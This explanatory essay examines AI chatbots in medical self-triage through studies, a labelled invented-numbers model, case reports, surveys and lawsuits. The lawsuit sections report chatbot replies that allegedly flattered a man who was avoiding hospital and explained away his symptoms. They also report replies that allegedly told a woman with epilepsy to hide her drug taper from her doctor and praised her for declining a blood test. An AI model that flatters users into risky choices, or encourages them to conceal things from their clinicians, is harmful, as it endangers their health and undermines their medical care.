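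Handover means passing the case to a clinician along with what the patient has already said, so that the patient doesn't have to start again. The Boston study tested a simple form of this, in which staff sent each doctor the AMIE conversation and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors said they had not had a chance to read this material, partly because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records system. In the other 44, doctors found the material helpful in 75% of cases, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the visit. One doctor considered it somewhat harmful.

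In interviews, doctors said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it checking details and discussing what to do. The study had no comparison group, though, so it can't show whether visits became shorter or patients became healthier. The supervising physicians also warned that a doctor might settle too early on a diagnosis the chatbot suggested.

Other services bring in a human sooner. Brodeur and colleagues report that a physician must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI's systems can hand a patient to a nurse, but the company uses them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis. In simulated consultations, an earlier version of AMIE took the patient's history and sent its assessment to a supervising doctor without giving the patient medical advice.

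Even with these arrangements, a chatbot would have to send obvious emergencies straight to an ambulance, because a fifteen-minute wait is short for a sore back but too long for a possible stroke. The arrangements would also need many clinicians. If even 1% of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week needed a clinician to review a conversation, and each review took five minutes, the reviews would take 250,000 hours a week, which is more than 6,000 clinicians working 40 hours each. A general chatbot that can't offer clinician review could at least write a short summary for the user to read to a nurse or show to a doctor.

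### How regulators treat triage advice

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals' decisions in 2016, but not software for patients. However, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2022 guidance that it did not intend to enforce the device rules for questionnaires that use a patient's symptoms to recommend a type of healthcare facility. Makers of general chatbots can also argue that their products fall outside the rules. The law looks mainly at the maker's intent, even though the risk depends on what people ask, and companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft state that their health features are not for diagnosis or treatment.

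UK law also relies on the maker's intended purpose, so a dedicated symptom checker can face stricter rules than a general chatbot that gives the same advice. The system is now under review. On 10 September, the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which contains 44 recommendations from an independent commission whose remit included AI-enabled medical devices, accountability and transparency. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all 44 on 6 October and set out first steps. Bone's *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* (2026) says the government promised an "agile approach to AI device regulation" that would support innovation and maintain patient safety. Accepting the recommendations does not change the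 law. A focus on devices will also do little for people who ask general chatbots about their symptoms unless the new rules cover products whose makers say they are not medical.

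## What happens when the advice is wrong, and when it is right

False reassurance is advice that leads someone with a serious condition to believe it is minor. It may keep a person with a blood clot at home, while another person with a clot goes to hospital only because a chatbot told them to. Chatbots reduce the number of missed emergencies only if they prompt more necessary hospital visits than they prevent.

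### Ten thousand complaints that feel minor

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten thousand people have a complaint that feels minor, and 100 of them need urgent care. Without a chatbot, 60 of the 100 seek care and 40 stay at home. Of the other 9,900 people, 30% also seek care, which makes 2,970 unnecessary visits.

Now all 10,000 ask a chatbot first. It flags 80% of the urgent cases and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. Users follow its advice 80% of the time and otherwise do what they would have done anyway. Of the 100 people who need urgent care, 64 receive a warning and follow it. Another 20 disregard the chatbot's advice, and 12 of those seek care anyway. In total, 76 seek care, so missed urgent cases fall from 40 to 24. Unneeded visits also fall, to about 2,180.

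ChatGPT Health got 48% of emergencies right in the original Mount Sinai test. A chatbot that flags the same share of urgent cases leaves about 50 people at home who need care, ten more than with no chatbot. If it still wrongly flags 20% of the harmless cases, it prevents as many unneeded visits as the better chatbot, so an insurer that counted only prevented visits would think the two equally good.

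The break-even point comes from a short formula. Let s be the share of urgent cases that the chatbot flags, u the share of people with urgent cases who would seek care unaided, and f the share of users who follow the advice:

share who seek care = f × s + (1 − f) × u

This is greater than u only when s is greater than u, so the chatbot reduces missed cases only if it detects more cases than people do unaided, which here means more than 60%. The more often users follow its advice, the larger the gain or loss, but the break-even point stays the same.

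Even a chatbot that clearly helps on average harms some people, which the totals don't show. The better chatbot flags 32 of the 40 people who would have stayed at home, and about 26 of those 32 seek care. But it fails to flag 12 of the 60 who would have sought care, and about ten of those 12 now stay at home.

| | Urgent cases flagged | Go, but would have stayed at home | Stay at home, but would have gone | Urgent cases missed |
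|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | – | – | 40 |
| Flags 80% | 80 | 26 | 10 | 24 |
| Flags 48% | 48 | 15 | 25 | 50 |
| Flags 80%, but only 30% when users play symptoms down | 60 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

### When the user and the chatbot make the same mistake

The chatbot's errors are probably related to the user's, although the two middle rows of the table are based on the assumption that they are not. For example, a man may not see a doctor because he has decided that the tightness in his chest is heartburn. He will probably ask the chatbot what helps with heartburn, and may leave out the most important fact, that the tightness came on when he climbed the stairs.

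In the last row, the chatbot still flags 80% of the 60 people who take their symptoms seriously, but only 30% of the 40 who play them down. That is 48 and 12 people, or 60 in total, which is the break-even point. The chatbot sends about ten people to care and keeps about ten others away, so 40 urgent cases go untreated, the same number as without it. A developer who tested the same chatbot on complete written case descriptions would still report that it detects 80% of urgent cases.

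The lower detection rate causes the damage, not the overlap itself. A chatbot that flagged 22 of the 40 and 58 of the 60 would still catch 80 people, and 24 would be missed.

Asking repeatedly can also make a good chatbot less safe, because a person who wants to stay at home needs only one reassuring reply to justify it. If each reply to a person with an urgent problem has an 80% chance of containing a warning, and the replies are independent, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one reply without a warning.

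### Case reports

Clinical case reports offer the firmest evidence that false reassurance happens, since doctors examined the patient and confirmed the illness. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who developed double vision after a heart procedure and asked ChatGPT about it. He relied on its mistaken explanation, which delayed his treatment. The attack passed, but the delay came when his risk of a full stroke was highest.

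This is a plain example of self-triage. The patient's sudden double vision was brief and painless, and it could have been a harmless effect of a recent procedure. A doctor who heard about the symptom and knew the patient had a heart problem would have wanted to rule out a stroke first.

The well-known report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT, then replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months and poisoned himself. He had no symptom to assess when he asked, so this was not self-triage. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't check what he had asked or what the chatbot had told him.

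A case report can show that something is possible, but a handful of them can't show how often it happens, because doctors write up the cases that surprise them. They are also less likely to report good outcomes. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and the person is having a heart attack, the doctor treats an ordinary heart attack and has nothing unusual to publish.

Perhaps for that reason, well-documented cases of a chatbot sending someone to care in time are hard to find. In one of the best, from the Chinese diary study, two chatbots urged the woman with the perforated eardrum to get it examined. The researchers had her diary entry from the time, so they didn't have to rely on her memory. But the injury was not life-threatening, and she might have sought care a few days later anyway.

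News stories report more dramatic successes, but these are often about diagnosis. In *A boy saw 17 doctors over 3 years for chronic pain* (2023), Holohan reports on a mother who typed her son's symptoms and scan notes into ChatGPT. It suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it, and a neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis. The family already had access to doctors and knew the boy needed one, and the chatbot helped them to see the right one.

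### What users report

Surveys cover far more people than case reports but rely on users to judge the advice. In a West Health survey, 11% of adults who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. The question covered all health advice, including diet and medicines, so the figure isn't specific to advice on when to seek care.

The 11% figure is also a poor measure of false reassurance. Someone who is wrongly told that a clot is a pulled muscle will, at least for a while, count the advice as good. People who recognise advice as unsafe are the least likely to follow it. Some of the 11% may also have been wrong to think the advice unsafe, since sound advice can seem reckless to someone who expects a prescription.

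The same survey's evidence of benefits has similar weaknesses. Twice as many users, 22%, said that AI had helped them identify issues earlier, and nobody checked their answers against medical records. An early warning is valuable if it leads to earlier treatment of a problem that matters, but "issues" could also include a harmless mole or a vitamin level slightly below normal.

Another 19% said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary medical tests or procedures, but it is hard for patients to know whether a test was unnecessary. A woman who skips a scan because a chatbot called it unnecessary will report a benefit even if the scan would have found a tumour, so this 19% could include some of the worst outcomes in the survey. It probably also includes many people who were right to skip a test or procedure, because doctors do order tests that change nothing.

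Almost half of recent users (46%) said AI had made them more confident in talking to a provider or asking questions. This is the most believable benefit because users can accurately report how confident they feel. It is also the most modest, since confidence doesn't by itself improve anyone's health.

In the survey by King's College London, 59% of British people who had used chatbots for health advice thought it was good for their own physical health, 10% thought it was bad and 30% thought it was neither. Users aged 18 to 24 were the most critical, with 19% calling it bad. Among the wider public, 36% thought such advice was good for people's physical health and 33% thought it was bad. Users have experience that non-users lack, but people who had a bad experience may have stopped using chatbots, and the survey could not include anyone who died or became too ill to respond after following bad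 advice.

False alarms also do harm, and doctors see it more easily because the patient turns up. In *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), dentist Andrew Elnazir says some patients arrive worried that they need a lot of work because of what a chatbot said about a photo of their teeth. A dark spot that looks like a cavity may only be a stain. The visit settles the question, but someone afraid of the bill may worry for weeks before booking.

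### A pastor in a recliner

Lawsuits contain much more detail than surveys, sometimes including the conversations themselves, but one side supplies the details and chooses what to quote. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reported that Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. Of the recent cases, his is the most directly about self-triage. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations, which no court has tested.

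Winters fell ill in 2022 and, by his account, doctors largely dismissed his symptoms until 2024, when he was diagnosed with a gut disorder and chronic prostatitis. At first he asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, fairly general questions. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, it told him when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such reminders became rarer as he used ChatGPT more and asked more personal questions.

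In June 2025 he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop the service. Emergency staff examined him and said his condition appeared stable. At home he described the episode to ChatGPT, which allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a malfunction of the nerves that control things such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in his recliner. Two days later he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph of the floor between himself and the recliner, and it explained how to get back to the chair.

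He stayed in the recliner for most of the next month. When he wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave". He called an ambulance on 13 July, hours after ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". He had a massive pulmonary embolism, with clots in both lungs.

The chatbot allegedly also told the man, who was too dizzy to stand, that his condition would be serious only after "8-10 more" episodes. But the sentence his lawyers quote at length is about how many episodes might leave someone permanently bedridden, and the rest is mostly their paraphrase. The full conversation would show whether ChatGPT told him to wait that long before seeing a doctor.

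According to the complaint, his doctors concluded that the large embolism developed because he had moved so little, which would mean that the advice to rest helped cause it. They also thought that smaller clots had possibly caused his earlier dizziness. If so, he may already have been seriously ill in June, and the main failure was explaining his symptoms away. Both failures could have occurred, but the second is harder to prove because the emergency staff who examined him in June didn't raise the alarm either.

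Either way, the alleged advice became more dangerous with time. Once ChatGPT had attributed Winters's symptoms to dysautonomia, it had a ready explanation for each new one, and it called his tender groin "very likely another minor piece of the long story". A doctor seeing Winters for the first time that morning would have had no such explanation in mind and might have suspected a clot, because Winters had hardly moved for weeks.

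OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He also said that newer models are better at identifying when a user should seek medical attention (Quartz, 2026). The company argued that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" is an oversimplification, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. Winters's own account partly supports that argument, since years of dismissive doctors had already taught him to look elsewhere.

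Winters wants damages, tighter limits on ChatGPT's diagnoses and treatment advice, and a suspension of ChatGPT Health until independent experts have reviewed its safety. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health six months after his embolism, so he had not used it beforehand.

### Two other lawsuits

Whether the Winters case was the first of its kind, as news coverage called it, depends on what counts as medical advice. The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, had already sued OpenAI in May 2026 over his fatal overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports their claim that he had followed ChatGPT's medical advice about mixing substances. Nelson was asking which drugs to combine rather than whether a symptom needed a doctor.

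The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman in Seattle with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October, mainly over advice about her medication. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), Wan was taking 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day and worried that it affected her speech when she had job interviews coming up. Her parents allege that in January GPT-4o gave her a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days, and advised her not to mention it at a doctor's appointment on 29 January. She declined a blood test that would have measured the drug, and the chatbot allegedly praised her for it. She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner found that it was a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

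Part of the case concerns self-triage. Wan had seizures and other symptoms as she cut the dose, and ChatGPT allegedly described them as part of her recovery, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). A seizure during withdrawal from an epilepsy drug is a reason to call a doctor that day. WPXI also cites a *New York Times* review of the logs, which found that she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. The chatbot sometimes told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly it didn't. A test that grades one reply to one message would miss this pattern, and might well have sampled one of ChatGPT's better answers.

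The drug's US label recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, so 25 days was not obviously too fast, although the family alleges that ChatGPT later sped the plan up. The greater danger was probably that no doctor was supervising the change and, as far as the reports show, she had no replacement drug. After her death, her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre, far below the laboratory's range of 3 to 14. But people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medication as prescribed, so the court will still have to decide whether the taper contributed. Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after Wan probably died.

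Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI has little to do with self-triage. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, describes it as a consumer-fraud case about inadequate warnings and restrictions, particularly for children. False medical advice is one of several allegations, along with encouragement of violence and self-harm, and the petition cites a case about a fatal combination of drugs. Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, announced the lawsuit on 14 October alongside her counterparts from Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia, who planned their own. The article includes no response from OpenAI.

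On 1 December Tanatarova mentioned the Winters, Wan and Iowa cases but reported no ruling in any of them. The courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot that gives bad medical advice is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a tool that someone misused. A draft bill in Utah would establish who, including AI developers, is legally responsible when AI errors harm patients.

### A doctor's visit or no care at all

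Winters's lawyers want the law to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician. Many defenders of health chatbots instead compare them with what people would otherwise have, which is often nothing. Because they use different standards, the two sides can disagree about whether a chatbot is safe even when they agree on how accurate it is.

Each comparison is right for some users. In the break-even formula, u is the share of people with urgent cases who would have sought care without the chatbot, and it can be anywhere from zero to one.

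| Without a chatbot, the person would have | The chatbot reduces missed cases if it | Who this describes |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at home | Flags any urgent cases at all | People who can't pay for or reach a doctor, or who would have ignored the symptom |
| Decided for themselves, perhaps after a web search | Flags more urgent cases than they would have recognised | Probably most people with a complaint that feels minor |
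| Seen a doctor | Misses fewer urgent cases than the doctor | People who drop a visit they had planned |

The first row is slightly too generous, because someone who stays at home on Monday may see a doctor on Thursday when they feel worse, and a reassuring reply on Monday can delay that visit too. The standard in the last row is very high but not impossible to meet, because doctors also miss things.

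The surveys give a rough idea of how users are spread across the rows. Among West Health's recent users, 14% turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit and 16% because they couldn't reach a doctor or other provider, and these groups probably overlap. Another 14% skipped a visit they would otherwise have made. The two extremes are therefore similar in size, and most users are somewhere in between. A person can also move from one row to another, for example when they lose their insurance or their clinic closes for the weekend.

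Winters and Wan both belong near the bottom of the table. Winters's wife is a nurse and his church was urging him to go to hospital, while Wan saw a doctor two weeks before she died. The law may partly explain why both cases involve people who had access to medical help. To win damages, a plaintiff generally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot, which is much harder for someone who had no doctor and would have stayed at home anyway. Lawsuits will therefore mostly involve people who would otherwise have seen a doctor, and will provide little evidence about the people chatbots are most likely to help.

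OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care does not fully match either side's view. If everyone followed that rule, ChatGPT's mistakes could not keep anyone away from a doctor. But people who ask whether a symptom needs a doctor are still deciding whether to seek care, and the rule doesn't tell them whether they should. Naheed Ali, a physician in Miami, gave Tanatarova a similar rule, that AI is a good place to prepare for an appointment and "a poor place to end one". That is sensible advice for people who have an appointment, but it doesn't help others decide whether to make one.

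Ali's practical suggestions are more useful to someone who doesn't. He recommends asking the chatbot for a range of possible causes, its sources, and the warning signs that mean you should see someone, which amounts to asking for safety-netting. He also warns against stopping or changing a medicine without talking to a pharmacist or doctor.

Altman has defended AI in terms of overall benefit. At the announcement of the Iowa lawsuit, Bird quoted his view that people should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for what AI offers them, and replied, "we refuse to accept that." Altman was talking about AI in general, but the invented population shows how the disagreement applies to health advice. The better chatbot prevents 26 missed emergencies and causes ten. Judged only by the total, it is clearly worth having. But the ten people it harms were about to get care, and they gain nothing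 from the help it gives the other 26 people.

A company could avoid those ten missed cases by designing a chatbot that never discourages anyone from a planned visit. In the example, missed cases would fall further, from 24 to about 14. But unneeded visits would rise from about 2,180 to about 4,080, because the chatbot would still send some people to the doctor needlessly and would no longer prevent any unneeded visits. That is roughly 200 extra visits for each additional urgent case caught. If a visit costs $200 and catching a case is worth $20,000, as in the earlier threshold example, the extra visits cost about twice what they are worth.

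Lawsuits may still push companies to make chatbots send too many people to doctors. A family can sue over a missed embolism, but hardly anyone sues because a chatbot sent them to a doctor who found nothing wrong. The company pays for the missed case, but patients and insurers pay for the needless visits, which also make other patients wait longer.

### Why the harm is hard to count

Most people reassured by a chatbot get better without being examined, so there is no record of which ones recovered despite wrong advice. Those who get worse eventually see a doctor, but the doctor has no routine reason to ask whether they consulted a chatbot first. Winters volunteered that he had, yet one doctor still wrote that his dysautonomia was "self-diagnosed from the internet". A search of hospital notes for "ChatGPT" would have missed that entry, though his occupational therapists did mention ChatGPT.

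Even a complete record would leave the cause uncertain. The man with double vision might have waited a day even if he had asked no one. A patient who has a stroke after a delay might have had it in the hospital anyway. The cause usually can't be determined for one person, so the harm can be seen only by comparing large groups.

Those groups have to be very large because serious illness is rare among complaints that feel minor. In the invented population, the better chatbot reduces missed cases from 40 to 24 in every 10,000 people. A randomised trial would need about 20,000 people with a chatbot and 20,000 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The Oxford trial could manage with 1,298 participants only because each received a written case with a known answer. But Google enrolled about 40,000 people in its SymptomAI study, so a trial of the necessary size is possible.

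Chatbot companies may be able to learn something sooner. The advice is in their logs and the outcome is usually only in hospital records, but users who connect their medical records to ChatGPT or Copilot bring the two together. With those users' permission, researchers could look for people who were reassured about a symptom and then went to hospital with a related emergency within, say, two weeks, and for people whom the chatbot sent to hospital and who turned out to need it. This would give the first real count of both groups, though it would not show what either would have done without a chatbot.
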